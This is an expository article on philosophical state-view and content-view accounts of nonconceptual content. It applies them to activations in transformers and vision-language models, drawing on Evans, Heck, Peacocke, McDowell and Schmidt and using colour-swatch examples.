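# State-view and content-view accounts of neural network representations

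## Representations, contents and functional roles

State-view and content-view accounts are rival explanations, from the philosophy of perception, of how perceiving something differs from believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) defines the content view as the view that perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content. On the state view, they may share one kind of content and differ in whether a subject needs concepts to have them. Philosophers framed the dispute with people and animals in mind, but artificial neural networks now add further cases. These networks are layered systems of simple computing units whose connection strengths come from training rather than from a programmer. Some of their internal states resemble perceptions because current input drives them. Others resemble beliefs because the network relies on them as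 true across many tasks.

People use the word "representation" for three different things: the physical or computational state that does the representing (the vehicle), what that state represents as being the case (its content), and the state's typical causes and effects (its functional role). This ambiguity makes it hard to say how far the resemblance goes.

### Vehicle and content

A pedestrian sees a cab coming and steps back onto the kerb. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, uses a case like this to introduce the usual explanation in cognitive science, which is that some part of the pedestrian's cognitive system stands for the cab, and computations over that part produce behaviour suited to the cab. This part is called the vehicle. It might be activity in a population of neurons in a brain, and in an artificial network it is usually a pattern of activations, the numbers that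 the units compute for a given input. The vehicle's content is that a cab is approaching, and this content determines when the vehicle represents correctly. If the pedestrian has only seen a reflection in a shop window, the vehicle misrepresents.

Different vehicles can have the same content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* treats "The earth moves" and "La terra si muove" as two ways of expressing one proposition, true in exactly the same circumstances. Nor does a vehicle determine its content by itself, since the same string of letters could have meant something else. Both points apply to activations, so a researcher who finds that two patterns differ numerically has found a difference in vehicle and needs a further argument to show a difference in content. The same argument is needed when two vehicles differ in format, which is how a vehicle is structured,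 for instance like a sentence or like a picture.

Contents also vary in size. A content can be a whole proposition, such as that a cab is approaching, which is either true or false. The concept *green* has a smaller content, the property of being green, which is neither true nor false. An activation pattern might likewise represent redness without representing any particular thing as red.

A theory of content determination says which facts about a state make it represent what it does. Such a theory has to leave room for error, because viewers make mistakes. Martínez begins with a toy theory, which nobody holds, that leaves no such room because it says a state represents whatever causes it. If a red wall in ordinary light and a white wall under a hidden red bulb cause the same state, then on this theory the state means "red, or white under a red bulb". It is correct in both cases, and the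 viewer is never mistaken. Teleosemantics, the most popular family of theories, accounts for error by appeal to function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, so a heart that does not pump is malfunctioning. Similarly, a state can misrepresent by failing to do something it has the function of doing.

Machine-learning researchers often apply "representation" to any activation pattern that correlates with a feature of the input, as Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Philosophers typically also require that the pattern carry information about the feature, that the system use that information in later processing, and that the pattern be capable of being wrong. Millière and Buckner allow that training could give a network's patterns the function that makes error possible, much as natural selection gives hearts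 their function. Because philosophers require the system to use the information, what a state does is part of the evidence for what it represents, so content and role are not wholly separate even though they are defined separately.

### One content in two roles

Two states can have the same content but different functional roles. Anna believes that it is raining, while Ben, whose fields are dry, wants it to rain. Both states have the content that it rains, but they have different causes and lead to different behavior.

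Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, divide the role of belief into conditions on input, output and internal workings. On the input side, beliefs respond to evidence, so the sight of rain typically produces Anna's belief. On the output side, the belief leads her to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if the belief were true. She wants to stay dry, so she takes an umbrella. Internally, she takes the belief as given when she reasons. If she also believes that rain cancels the match, she concludes that the match is off. Ben's desire, by contrast, is not removed by a clear sky, and it leads him to do whatever he believes will bring rain. In an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a man who wants rain and believes that it will not rain unless he washes his car washes it.

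The two states also fail in different ways. If the day stays dry, Anna's belief is false and she ought to give it up, whereas Ben's desire is merely unsatisfied. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because a belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas with a desire the world is supposed to fit it.

Fodor turned the pattern into a general theory, in which having an attitude towards a proposition means standing in a certain computational relation to an inner representation that means that proposition. The relation determines whether the attitude is a belief or a desire, and the representation can have the same meaning in both cases. If Fodor is right, a difference in functional role does not prove a difference in content, so inferring a difference in content requires further support.

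Martínez notes that many theorists distinguish indicative content, which informs, from imperative content, which directs its recipient to make something the case. On that view, Anna's and Ben's states differ in content, and part of what Fodor assigned to role belongs to content instead. Other philosophers challenge this picture differently, by identifying a belief with a pattern of dispositions to act, think and feel. On their view, no single inner vehicle has to be the belief, so researchers who search for one inside a network may be looking for the wrong kind of thing.

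The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz challenges the independence of role and content. He imagines a state that has the full functional role of a desire for coffee, but to which some causal relations give the content that horses can fly. The state cannot be a desire that horses fly, because it lacks that desire's role and instead leads its owner to the kitchen. Nor is it a belief or hope about horses. Schwarz takes this to be a fatal problem for theories that fix content without regard to role. The case does count against the idea that any content could go with any role, but it does not refute the weaker claim that one content can occur in two roles, which is all that the example of the rain requires.

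### Why perception and belief are the standard contrast

Belief and desire make the distinction clear, but the two views disagree about perception and belief. Perception and belief both represent how things are, so direction of fit does not distinguish them. Their roles still differ greatly, even when they are about the same thing, as when a person sees that the traffic light is red and believes that it is red.

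Present stimulation sustains perception. A visitor to Times Square who shuts her eyes stops seeing it, though she can go on believing that it is in front of her. In *Border Disputes*, Clarke and Beck (2023) discuss this dependence on stimulation as one of five ways to distinguish perception from cognition. The other four appeal to phenomenology (what it is like to be in a state), whether the subject can revise the state, the insulation of perceptual processing from thought, and format. Someone can believe for years that birds are cute but actively think so only now and then, perhaps while watching a sparrow. People also draw conclusions by combining beliefs formed at quite different times.

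A perception and a belief about the same thing can even conflict. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing in opposite directions, and one line looks longer. Evidence from measuring the lines changes the viewer's belief about their lengths but not how they look, so the two states disagree.

The border between perception and thought is less clear in other cases. When a woman recognises a distant figure as her mother, the recognition seems perceptual, yet she can close her eyes and continue to think that the figure is her mother. Very brief visual memory, which holds a good deal of visual detail for up to half a second, is also hard to classify. A test that strictly required present stimulation for perception would class it with thought, a result that the philosopher Tyler Burge calls "clearly unacceptable". Some theorists conclude that science should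 drop the distinction. Clarke and Beck are rightly less quick to do so, since few real distinctions are perfectly sharp and some cases can be clear even when others are doubtful.

It is safest to begin by classifying a network's states by their functional role, which does not imply that the network experiences anything. A state is perception-like if current input drives it and it supplies information to later processing. A belief-like state is one that the network uses as true across many tasks, though it may still fall well short of human belief.

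### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) together. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is the same wherever that token occurs. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each vector with a weighted mixture of information from other positions in the sequence, with more weight on more relevant information. In models that generate text, attention uses only earlier positions. Millière and Buckner give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy". The vector for "it" starts out the same as in any other sentence, but after some layers the vector can carry information that links the word to "class". The model uses the vectors from the last layer to compute a probability for each possible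 next token.

These intermediate vectors, called activations, are the vehicles that most interpretability research examines. They exist only while the model processes an input. What the model has learned in training persists in its weights, the connection strengths, which stay fixed from one input to the next. Since every activation depends on some current input, applying the test of present stimulation requires asking what the input contributes. A picture of a tomato supplies the information that the tomato is red, while the question "What colour are ripe tomatoes?" prompts the model to produce information that its weights already hold.

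Images enter in much the same way as words. *From Pixels to Prompts* describes the common procedure, in which a *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026)-style encoder

 cuts the picture into small square patches, for instance of 16 by 16 pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 of them. The encoder flattens each patch into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector, and runs the vectors through transformer layers of its own. The vector for one patch thereby comes to reflect the rest of the picture as well as its own pixels.

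A vision-language model, which takes images and text together, has to get these vectors into a language model. Most large ones join three parts, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making such models cheaper to run: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, set out the steps. The encoder turns the image into vectors v₁, …, vₘ. The projector, often a very small network, maps each of these to a vector pᵢ = proj(vᵢ) of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model then receives a single sequence,

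(p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₙ),

where e₁, …, eₙ are the vectors for the words of the prompt. From there on, image positions and word positions go through the same layers, and attention lets the word positions draw on the image positions.

In their controlled setup, Krojer and colleagues trained only the projector, on images with captions, and left the encoder and the language model unchanged. The language model's weights therefore come from text alone, and it processes image vectors using mechanisms it learned for words.

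Real systems vary this scheme. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes models in which the projector compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one vector, and the system also injects visual information from several encoder layers into corresponding layers of the language model. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) describes "native" models, which have no separate encoder. Image patches and words go through only a light initial conversion before one transformer processes both. Such a model has no visual component whose output could be called the end of perception.

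Researchers study activations with three main tools, though how far these tools can settle questions of content is disputed. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In a causal intervention, researchers change, remove or transplant activations and observe what changes downstream. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network trained to reconstruct each activation vector from a few components in a large learned set, in the hope that each component will correspond to a recognisable feature.

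Suppose a vision-language model receives a picture of a red patch and, separately, the sentence "the patch is red". When asked for the colour of the patch, it outputs "red" both times. The activations differ, and so do their causes, since one input arrives as pixels through an encoder and the other as words. The picture also supplies a particular shade and position that the sentence leaves out, though the model may not retain them. Do the model's states in the two cases differ in what they represent, or only in what they do?

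## What the state view and the content view claim

A picture of a red patch and the sentence "the patch is red" put a model into states with different causes. To judge whether the states also differ in content, a researcher needs a rule for which contents can legitimately be ascribed to a system. The dispute between the state view and the content view arose from one such rule.

### The conceptual constraint

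Someone believes that her car is in the driveway. A physicist could describe this situation in terms of particles, but that description would misreport her belief, because she does not think of the car that way. Examples like this support what philosophers call the conceptual constraint, the principle that a description of what a person believes or asserts should use only concepts that the person has.

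The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the appeal of the constraint to two thoughts. The first is that a specification of content should be faithful to how the subject apprehends the world, and the second is that this depends on which concepts she has. Philosophers who reject the first thought lift the constraint for every kind of state, including beliefs. Those who accept it but hold that there are ways of apprehending the world without concepts lift the constraint only for particular states, usually perceptions, the states of animals and infants, and processing below the level of the person. For instance, David Marr's theory of vision includes early visual states that represent zero-crossings, mathematically defined points in an image that often mark edges. Most people who can see have no concept of a zero-crossing.

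Gareth Evans brought the idea of nonconceptual content into analytic philosophy in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). He held that perceptual systems supply nonconceptual information, which becomes conscious only when it reaches a system that thinks and applies concepts. Later writers have mostly discussed conscious experience instead. The difference matters for neural networks because someone who thinks that experience is wholly conceptual can still accept nonconceptual content below the level of the person, as Heck points out in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* (2007). An edge detector in an early layer of a network is therefore not a counterexample to their view.

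In *Introducing Modest Nonconceptualism*, Schmidt allows the word "concept" to stand for a component of a content, a cognitive ability, or a mental representation. Philosophers who ask whether a state requires concepts normally mean abilities, while those who ask whether a content consists of concepts mean components.

They also disagree about how much an ability has to involve. Speaks (2009), in *Nonconceptual content*, suggests a weak reading, on which someone possesses a concept if she can have thoughts that involve it. *The Psychofunctionalist Argument Against Nonconceptualism* assumes that concept possession is whatever judgement and belief require. Heck attributes a more demanding idea to Evans and his early critics. To have the concept *horse* is to have an ability to think of a thing as a horse, and this ability must help to explain why one can have all sorts of beliefs about horses.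 The claim that belief requires concepts is close to trivial on the weak reading, but on the demanding reading it is an empirical claim that could turn out false.

### Heck's distinction

Evans's claim that perception is nonconceptual can be read in several ways. Kelly (1998), in *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?*, considered four, among them that humans and animals share perceptual content and that perceptual content is independent of belief. The division that shaped the later debate comes from Heck (2000), in *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"*. Evans and others had argued that a person's beliefs depend on her concepts while her perceptions do not. Heck observed that this is a claim about what it takes to be in a state, and that it does not immediately imply anything about what sort of content the state has.

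To state the two views exactly, let M(s, p) mean that subject s is in a state of type M with content p. Let K(p) be the set of concepts that a specification of p requires. This set does not include every concept that could pick out some part of p, only one for each element, chosen to fit the subject's perspective. A type of state M is concept-dependent if and only if

□∀s∀p [M(s, p) → ∀c ∈ K(p): s possesses c].

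The box means "necessarily", so no possible subject can be in a state of type M while lacking one of the concepts. A type of state is concept-independent if this condition fails, that is, if

◇∃s∃p∃c [M(s, p) ∧ c ∈ K(p) ∧ s does not possess c],

where the diamond means "possibly". One possible subject who lacks one relevant concept is enough. A colour scientist may have a concept for every shade she sees, yet her visual states still belong to a concept-independent type if someone without those concepts could have them too.

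On the state view, belief is concept-dependent, perception is concept-independent, and the two may still have contents of a single kind. On the content view,

∀p∀q [(a perception can have content p ∧ a belief can have content q) → p and q differ in kind].

Two states can have different contents without having different kinds of content. For example, nobody thinks the belief that it is raining and the belief that it is snowing have different kinds of content. A very detailed belief is still a belief, so extra detail isn't enough to make a different kind of content either.

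Heck gives the example of seeing that a cup is yellow and so believing that it is. If perception and belief can share a content, the belief can take its content directly from the perception, and it is easy to understand how the perception can be a reason for the belief. On the content view, strictly speaking, nobody ever believes exactly what she sees, so its defenders need another account of how perceptions justify beliefs. Heck accepts this and thinks that philosophers can provide one.

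Some defenders of the content view prefer a weaker claim than the formula above, namely that every perceptual content has at least some element of a kind that belief contents lack. Evans seems to have thought that concepts never figure in what people see, but Christopher Peacocke allows that they sometimes do, alongside elements that are never conceptual. Schmidt likewise grants that someone who has learned to recognise yarrow may have an experience whose content includes the concept *yarrow*.

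### The same line under other names

Speaks calls a state's content *absolutely* nonconceptual if it is a different kind of content from the contents of beliefs and thoughts. It is *relatively* nonconceptual, for a given person at a given time, if it includes something that the person does not grasp at that time. According to Speaks, neither trivially entails the other. The relative notion is close to the state view but depends on the person and the time. Suppose a child sees a certain shade on Monday, learns a concept for it on Tuesday, and sees it again on Wednesday. Her experience may have relatively nonconceptual content on Monday but not on Wednesday, even if the content is the same. By Heck's definition, both experiences belong to the same concept-independent type.

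Crowther's *Two conceptions of conceptualism and nonconceptualism* (2006) calls the two readings compositional and possessional. Content is nonconceptual in the compositional sense if it does not consist of concepts, and in the possessional sense if a subject can be in a state with that content without possessing the concepts that characterise the content. Crowther allows content to be conceptual on one reading and nonconceptual on the other.

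The compositional claim can be true when the content view is false, though the two are easy to confuse. Heck's content view compares perception with belief, whereas the compositional claim concerns perception alone. In *Relativizing the Opposition between Content and State Nonconceptualism*, de Sá Pereira (2015) also uses the compositional claim to define nonconceptual content. If the contents of perceptions and beliefs both consisted of ordinary objects and properties, perceptual content would be nonconceptual in the compositional sense, but the content view would be false because the two kinds of state would not differ in the kind of content they have.

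Byrne, in *Perception and conceptual content* (2005), uses the more systematic labels "state" and "content" conceptualism and nonconceptualism. He characterises conceptual content as the kind of content that beliefs have. But Schmidt (2015) points out in the chapter *Nonconceptual Content* that, under Byrne's definitions, any state that requires the relevant concepts automatically has conceptual content. State conceptualism therefore entails content conceptualism by stipulation. The inference from state nonconceptualism to content nonconceptualism remains open to dispute, and it is the one Byrne criticises.

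Other definitions don't separate the state view from the content view. In Bermúdez and Macpherson's *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience* (1998), the content of an experience is nonconceptual if a creature can have the experience without having the concepts that specify that content. This definition of a kind of content includes a condition on the creature. *The Psychofunctionalist Argument* avoids the problem by applying the terms "conceptual" and "nonconceptual" only to *states*, which is safer.

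### Possessing a concept and exercising it

Schmidt thinks all the definitions in terms of possession are too weak. In *Concept Possession Isn't Good Enough*, she compares concepts to postal addresses. Opening a German bank account requires an address, but we learn little from this about what a bank account is, and nothing about how much money is in one. Likewise, a concept might be a background condition for a state without playing any part in it.

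She therefore defines conceptual states by what a subject does with her concepts in being in the state. A type of state is conceptual if and only if

□∀s∀p [M(s, p) → ∀c ∈ K(p): s exercises c in being in M].

Her example in *Yes, We Can* is an inference. Dagmar believes that this cat is orange and that cats are animals, and she concludes that some animals are orange. In doing so, she exercises her abilities to think of this cat, of cats, of animals and of being orange, in different combinations. Someone who had those abilities but was thinking only about lunch would not be exercising them.

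Every state that requires exercising a concept also requires possessing it, since nobody can exercise a concept she lacks. But a state could require possession without exercise, and Schmidt finds a possible example in Michael Tye's theory of experience. According to Tye, the contents of perception are nonconceptual but must be poised to affect the central cognitive system. Schmidt cautiously takes this to mean that a perceiver must have concepts with which she could form matching beliefs, though the experience itself does not use them. Such an experience is a conceptual state if the test is possession, but a nonconceptual one if the test is exercise.

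Some people who think perception is conceptual would not accept the word "exercise". John McDowell prefers to say that experience draws on or "actualises" conceptual abilities, because perceivers do not actively assemble what they see. Schmidt complains that this is obscure.

Her point about background conditions seems right, and it also applies to networks. Which concepts a trained model possesses, if any, would depend on what it can do across many inputs. Whether it exercises one of them in a particular activation pattern depends on how it processes the current input. A model could sort objects by colour in many other tasks without using that ability in the early layers that process a given image. However, possession is easier to test from the outside, because testing it does not require tracing which abilities contribute to a given state.

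### Four combinations

The claims about states and about contents can be combined in four ways.

| | Perception and belief have the same kind of content | Perception and belief have different kinds of content |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception requires concepts** | McDowell and Bill Brewer | Tye, on Schmidt's cautious reading and by the possession test |
| **Perception does not require concepts** | The "state view" as Heck (2000), José Luis Bermúdez and Josefa Toribio use the term | Schmidt |

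The top right-hand corner is nearly empty. Byrne's definitions rule out the position there, and Schmidt finds that none of the usual motivations supports it when the state claim is about exercise. The Tye example suggests that the position is at least coherent when the state claim is only about possession.

The label "state view" can mislead because, as the table shows, philosophers use it for different positions. Schmidt reports that Heck (2000), Bermúdez and Toribio use it for the view that perception does not require concepts but has the same kind of content as belief. Byrne's state nonconceptualism covers the whole bottom row because it makes no claim about kinds of content. In a 2007 paper, Heck moves toward this broader usage, describing the state view as "wholly neutral" about what perceptual contents are, and warns readers in a footnote not to try to reconcile the new distinction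 with the old one.

On the neutral usage, the state view and the content view are compatible, and Schmidt endorses both. They conflict when someone claims that perception and belief differ only in concept-dependence, not in kind of content. A critic who shows that perception and belief have different kinds of content refutes this stronger claim but not the neutral state view.

### Four candidates for content

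The phrase "kind of content" has not yet been explained. Philosophers can use several sorts of abstract object as contents, and a good choice makes the relations among beliefs easy to see, just as real numbers suit temperature because objects can be ordered from colder to hotter. Heck illustrates a bad choice with a deliberately silly proposal to assign every belief an ordinal number (first, second, third, and on past infinity). There are enough ordinals for every belief, but people who believe two things tend to believe their conjunction when the question arises, and nothing in the natural order of the ordinals corresponds to conjunction.

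One account treats contents as sets of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. The content that the patch is red is the set of worlds in which the patch is red. The conjunction of two contents is the overlap of their sets, and the negation of a content is all the worlds outside its set. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argues that all content is of this sort. Since few believers have heard of possible worlds, his account removes the conceptual constraint from belief as well as perception. It also makes the content view false, because all states then have the same kind of content. Of the two views, only the state view could still distinguish perception from belief.

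Someone who accepts only part of Stalnaker's view can avoid this. *The Psychofunctionalist Argument* mentions sets of *centred* worlds, which are worlds with a marked individual and time, as a possible form of nonconceptual content. If perceptions had centred contents and beliefs had uncentred ones, there would again be two kinds of content.

The usual objection to sets of worlds is that they are too coarse. Heck notes that the belief that water is H₂O and the belief that salt is NaCl are true in the same worlds but affect people's behavior differently.

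**Russellian propositions** are made up of the objects and properties they are about. The content that the patch is red can be written ⟨the patch, redness⟩. Water and salt are different parts, so the chemical beliefs now have different contents. If perceptions and beliefs both have Russellian contents, the content view is again false, and any difference between them must have another source. Speaks thinks the only plausible case for absolutely nonconceptual content would combine an argument that perceptual content is Russellian with a separate argument that thoughts have Fregean content.

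The parts of a **Fregean proposition** are ways of thinking of things, which Gottlob Frege called senses. In de Sá Pereira's example, Tybalt believes that Romeo loves Juliet but rejects the claim that the son of Montague loves her, because he does not know that Romeo is Montague's son. Both thoughts correspond to the same Russellian proposition, which contains the man himself, but to different Fregean propositions, because Tybalt has two ways of thinking of him.

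If senses are concepts, the conceptual constraint follows almost immediately, because it is hard to see how anyone could take an attitude to a complex of concepts without having those concepts. It is also hard to see how a perception could have such a content if the perceiver lacked them. This is a problem for the state view, since it suggests that either perceivers have all the concepts after all or perception has some other kind of content. The argument is not decisive, however, since Tim Crane gives perception a broadly Fregean content while treating the state and content claims as independent.

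Peacocke developed the account of scenario content specifically for perception in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). A scenario is a way of filling out the space around a perceiver. It has an origin and directions fixed by the perceiver's body, and it determines whether there is a surface at each point and, if so, its colour, texture and orientation. The perception is correct if the actual space around the perceiver is filled out that way. Schmidt favours scenarios because they reflect what it is like to be in the middle of a perceived scene, and Heck is sympathetic to something similar. If perceptions have scenarios as contents and beliefs have propositions, the content view is true, whatever concepts the perceiver has.

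De Sá Pereira concludes that there is no such thing as *the* content of an experience. Fregean contents best explain how someone can see the same thing twice without recognising it, and if we use them, the content view prevails. Russellian propositions or sets of worlds better explain how two creatures attend to the same object from different positions, and these favour the state view. Schmidt too allows an experience a second content, the state of affairs in the world that it is directed at, and a belief can share this content.

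This pluralism has some merit, since one state can be part of more than one explanation. But accepting it should not mean returning to the idea that any convenient label will do. Heck's point about the ordinals still applies, and each content a theorist assigns must explain something about how the states relate to one another or to behaviour.

### Two swatches of red

In an example that illustrates the differences, a model receives an image of two colour swatches. The left swatch, L, has a hue of 12° on the colour wheel, and the right swatch, R, has a hue of 15°. The model answers correctly that the swatches differ in colour, but the only colour word it has for either is "red".

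The example also assumes that the model has no other concept of either hue, not even one it could express as "that shade", and that its visual state represents each hue. Correct answers alone would not establish the second assumption, because a network might detect a boundary between the swatches without representing the hue on either side.

| Kind of content | Perception-like state | Belief-like state |
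|---|---|---|
| Sets of worlds | {w : L is 12° and R is 15° in w} | {w : L and R are red in w} |
| Russellian | ⟨L, hue 12°⟩, ⟨R, hue 15°⟩ | ⟨L, redness⟩, ⟨R, redness⟩ |
| Fregean | ways of presenting L and R as having their exact hues | ways of thinking of L and R, each joined to the concept *red* |
| Scenario | 12° at each point in the left region, 15° at each point in the right | some proposition that L and R are red |

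If contents are sets of worlds, the perceptual content is a subset of the belief content, since both swatches are red in every world where they have those exact hues. The perceptual content is more specific but of the same kind. Russellian contents are also of the same kind, though the perceptual content contains determinate hues and the belief content contains redness. The number 12 need not mean anything to the model in either case, because it is part of how the researcher picks out the hue. A defender of the state view can say that the model needs the concept *red* for its belief-like state but no concept of 12° for its perception-like state.

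In the Fregean row, if the perceptual content used only the concept *red*, it would present L and R alike and could not explain why the model's output is that they differ. If it used a concept of 12°, it would include a concept the model does not have. The remaining option is a nonconceptual way of presenting the hue, and accepting that option means accepting the content view.

Scenario content leads directly to the content view, but the account needs some adjustment because a model that receives a still image has no body at the centre of a surrounding space. Unless the model also represents depth, the nearest equivalent to a scenario is an arrangement of hues within the picture's frame.

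Suppose that researchers now teach the model a name for each hue, and that it gains concepts by learning to reason with these names in other tasks, while its visual processing stays the same. If contents are sets of worlds or Russellian propositions, the model can now believe exactly what it perceives. Its visual states still belong to a concept-independent type, because the untrained version was in the same states without the concepts. If the visual state has scenario content, the new belief matches the perception in more detail but still has a different kind of content. Teaching the model new words can therefore change how the state claim applies to it on a particular occasion (in Speaks's relative sense) without changing how the content claim applies.

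The model's success at telling the swatches apart is consistent with every row of the table, so it gives no reason to prefer one kind of content to another. If we assume that the model represents each hue, its success is evidence that its visual representations are finer-grained than its vocabulary.

### Specifying content without words

The swatch example relied on a colour wheel, which gives a researcher a precise name for each hue. Much of what we see has no such scale, and Chrisley and Parthemore start from this problem in *Synthetic Phenomenology*. People usually specify a content with words that express it, as "that it is raining" expresses what Anna believes. Chrisley and Parthemore argue that no words can adequately express nonconceptual aspects of visual experience. They propose using depictions instead, which are images that either reproduce the content in whoever looks at them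 or simply refer to it.

They suggest producing the depictions with a robot, real or virtual, that perceives and acts. The robot models an organism, and the images it generates specify what that organism's visual experience represents. The robot does not need to have experiences itself, because a model need not share every property of what it models. It has to be active because of practical problems in generating the images and fitting them together.

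For the swatches, a researcher could point to two printed patches and say that the model represents the colours as being like these. This description would not attribute concepts to the model or require a technical name for the hues. The researcher would also need a convention for reading the picture, because a printed patch has a size, a texture and edges as well as a hue, and the model may represent only some of these. A successful depiction would not favour the content view, since a picture can specify a set of possible worlds just as well as it can specify a scenario.

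## Whether arguments about concepts reach conclusions about content

Philosophers who argue for nonconceptual content usually start from cases in which a subject perceives something without having a concept of it. People see more shades than they have colour concepts for, and a dog can see a telephone without knowing what telephones are. These cases concern only what a subject needs in order to be in a perceptual state, so defenders of the content view need a further argument to get from missing concepts to a difference in content.

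### Fineness of grain

Evans asked, rhetorically, whether anyone really has as many colour concepts as there are shades she can tell apart. English has about eleven basic colour terms, while people can discriminate millions of shades, as Laurence and Margolis (2012) note in *The Scope of the Conceptual*. Suppose someone looks at two chips of very similar reds, which a colour scientist would call red27 and red29. She sees that they differ, but the most she can judge about either is that it is red. The argument from fineness of grain goes like this:

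1. Her experience represents the exact shade of each chip.
2. A specification of that content requires concepts of red27 and red29.
3. She has no such concepts.
4. So a subject can have a perception without having the concepts that specify its content.
5. So perceptions have a different kind of content from beliefs.

The first four lines concern what it takes to be in the state, so they do not establish the last line, which is about kinds of content.

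John McDowell rejects line 3. While the chip is in front of her, the perceiver can think of its colour as "that shade", and this demonstrative concept is exactly as fine-grained as what she sees. When she goes on to believe that the chip is red, she loses detail, but on McDowell's account she has only moved from a more specific conceptual content to a less specific one.

This reply works only if "that shade" expresses a real concept. McDowell accepts that someone who has a concept must be able to use it in thought after the sample has gone, if only for a short time, so he treats the concept as an ability to recognise the shade. Sean Kelly calls this requirement the re-identification condition. It is a problem for McDowell because people's memory for colour is coarser than their perception of it. Someone may clearly see that two adjacent chips differ and, moments later, be unable to say which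 one she is looking at. Michael Tye remarks that he could not go into a paint store and pick out red29 from a chart. Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, adds that better memory would not help. A person who sees a shade for the first time cannot be recognising it, yet her experience is already specific, as she could show by matching two samples in view.

Some conceptualists respond by weakening or dropping the condition. Laurence and Margolis's observation that ordinary colour concepts can fail it too gives them some support. People may call a circle purple against a red background and the same circle red against a purple one, but nobody concludes that *red* is not a concept. This shows that a concept need not guarantee recognition in all surroundings. It is less useful against the memory objection, in which recognition fails even though the surroundings stay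 the same.

Peacocke accepts that some demonstrative concepts last only as long as the experience, so he does not insist on re-identification. But he objects that these concepts depend on the experience for their existence. Heck similarly objects that a person can think "that shade" because she sees the shade, so seeing it cannot consist in having the concept. Bill Brewer denies that either the experience or the concept comes first. On his view, to experience a colour sample is to entertain a content that includes the demonstrative concept. Heck also imagines someone who hallucinates a shade that she has never experienced before and that exists nowhere in nature. "That shade" would then seem to refer to nothing.

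Kelly has another objection, which does not depend on memory. When the sun falls on part of a white wall, the sunlit and shaded parts look different, though the perceiver sees both as the same white. "That colour" refers to the same property in both cases, so it cannot capture the difference. Peacocke also defends nonconceptual content, but he thinks a conceptualist could capture the difference with concepts of illumination.

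Even if McDowell is right about demonstratives, he has not shown that perception is conceptual. Abath, in *Nonconceptual Content and Recognitional Capacities*, distinguishes the claim that perceivers lack the relevant concepts from the claim that they do not need them. McDowell's reply answers only the first claim. To establish conceptualism, he would have to show that nobody could have the experience without the concepts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and the fact that perceivers can have the concept "that shade" does not show this.

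### Animals and infants

A dog looking at a mobile phone presumably has a visual experience similar to its owner's. The dog has no concept of a mobile phone, so the experience does not require that concept. Evans reasoned similarly. Kelly explains in *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?* that Evans reserved "belief" for states connected with judgement and reasons. Evans assumed that animals have no such states, and inferred that the perception and memory we share with them must be more primitive than belief. Peacocke has come to regard the comparison with animals and infants as the most important reason for accepting nonconceptual content.

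One premise is about content, since it requires the dog and its owner to represent at least some of the same things. But it compares only their perceptions, so it doesn't settle whether a belief could also have the kind of content those perceptions share.

Laurence and Margolis think the argument fails even as an argument about states. The dog lacks the concept *mobile phone*, but it might have simpler concepts, such as *silver*, *shiny* and *rectangular*, and its experience might involve them. They accuse nonconceptualists of a "conceptualization-reconceptualization fallacy". When someone sees a phone and comes to believe it is a phone, she applies a concept that her perception did not involve. It does not follow that her perception involved no concepts, because she may have moved from one set of concepts to another. Tim Crane had already noted this possibility in *The nonconceptual content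 of experience* (1992). An infant and a scientist who look at a cathode ray tube might both see it as tubular, grey and shiny, using shared observational concepts.

The concept *mobile phone* would then not belong to K(p), the set of concepts required to specify the perception, so the dog's ignorance of phones would not be evidence that its perception is concept-independent. The same criticism applies to the argument from fineness of grain, since perceptions might involve finer concepts than the beliefs people form from them.

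A nonconceptualist could answer the criticism by claiming that dogs have no concepts at all, but she would have to defend that claim, which is much stronger than the claim that dogs have no concept of a phone. McDowell instead denies that the dog and its owner share any content. According to Schmidt's chapter *Nonconceptual Content*, he allows creatures without concepts a "perceptual sensitivity" to their surroundings that has no content. This position is consistent, but it gives up the natural explanation of why dogs and people avoid the same obstacles.

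### Learning a concept

Peacocke gives the example of a student who learns the concept *pyramid* by looking at pyramids. Her experience of a pyramid must give her good reason to apply the concept, since *pyramid* is supposed to be an observational concept. But the experience cannot already involve the concept, because she is still learning it. Peacocke concludes that she can experience something as pyramid-shaped before she has the concept.

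Here too a critic can suggest that the experience involves other concepts. Perhaps the student sees triangular faces that meet at a point, and already has concepts of triangles and points. This time the suggestion only postpones the problem, because she presumably learned those concepts from experience too. If we trace her learning back, we come either to an experience that did not involve the concept she learned from it or to concepts she never learned. Adina Roskies argues that those who reject the nonconceptual experience must accept an implausible amount of innate conceptual knowledge. Concept learning therefore supports the state view better than the comparison with animals does, though it only shows that some perceptions come before some concepts.

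José Luis Bermúdez tries to bring content into the argument. People acquire observational concepts partly because they can tell things apart by sight, and he thinks they can do this because of how things look to them, which is a matter of perceptual content. Sanhueza Rodríguez (2021) replies in *Nonconceptualism and content independence* that how things look to people may instead depend on their ability to tell things apart, or be nothing more than that ability.

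Peacocke offers a more direct argument about content, based on an example from the physicist Ernst Mach. The same figure can look like a square or like a regular diamond. In the first case the viewer sees it as symmetrical about the bisectors of its sides, and in the second as symmetrical about the bisectors of its angles. The concepts *square* and *regular diamond* differ by Frege's test, because someone can rationally judge that a floor plan is square without judging that it is a regular diamond. Peacocke explains this difference by the two ways of seeing the figure, which he says belong to the content of the experience but are not themselves concepts.

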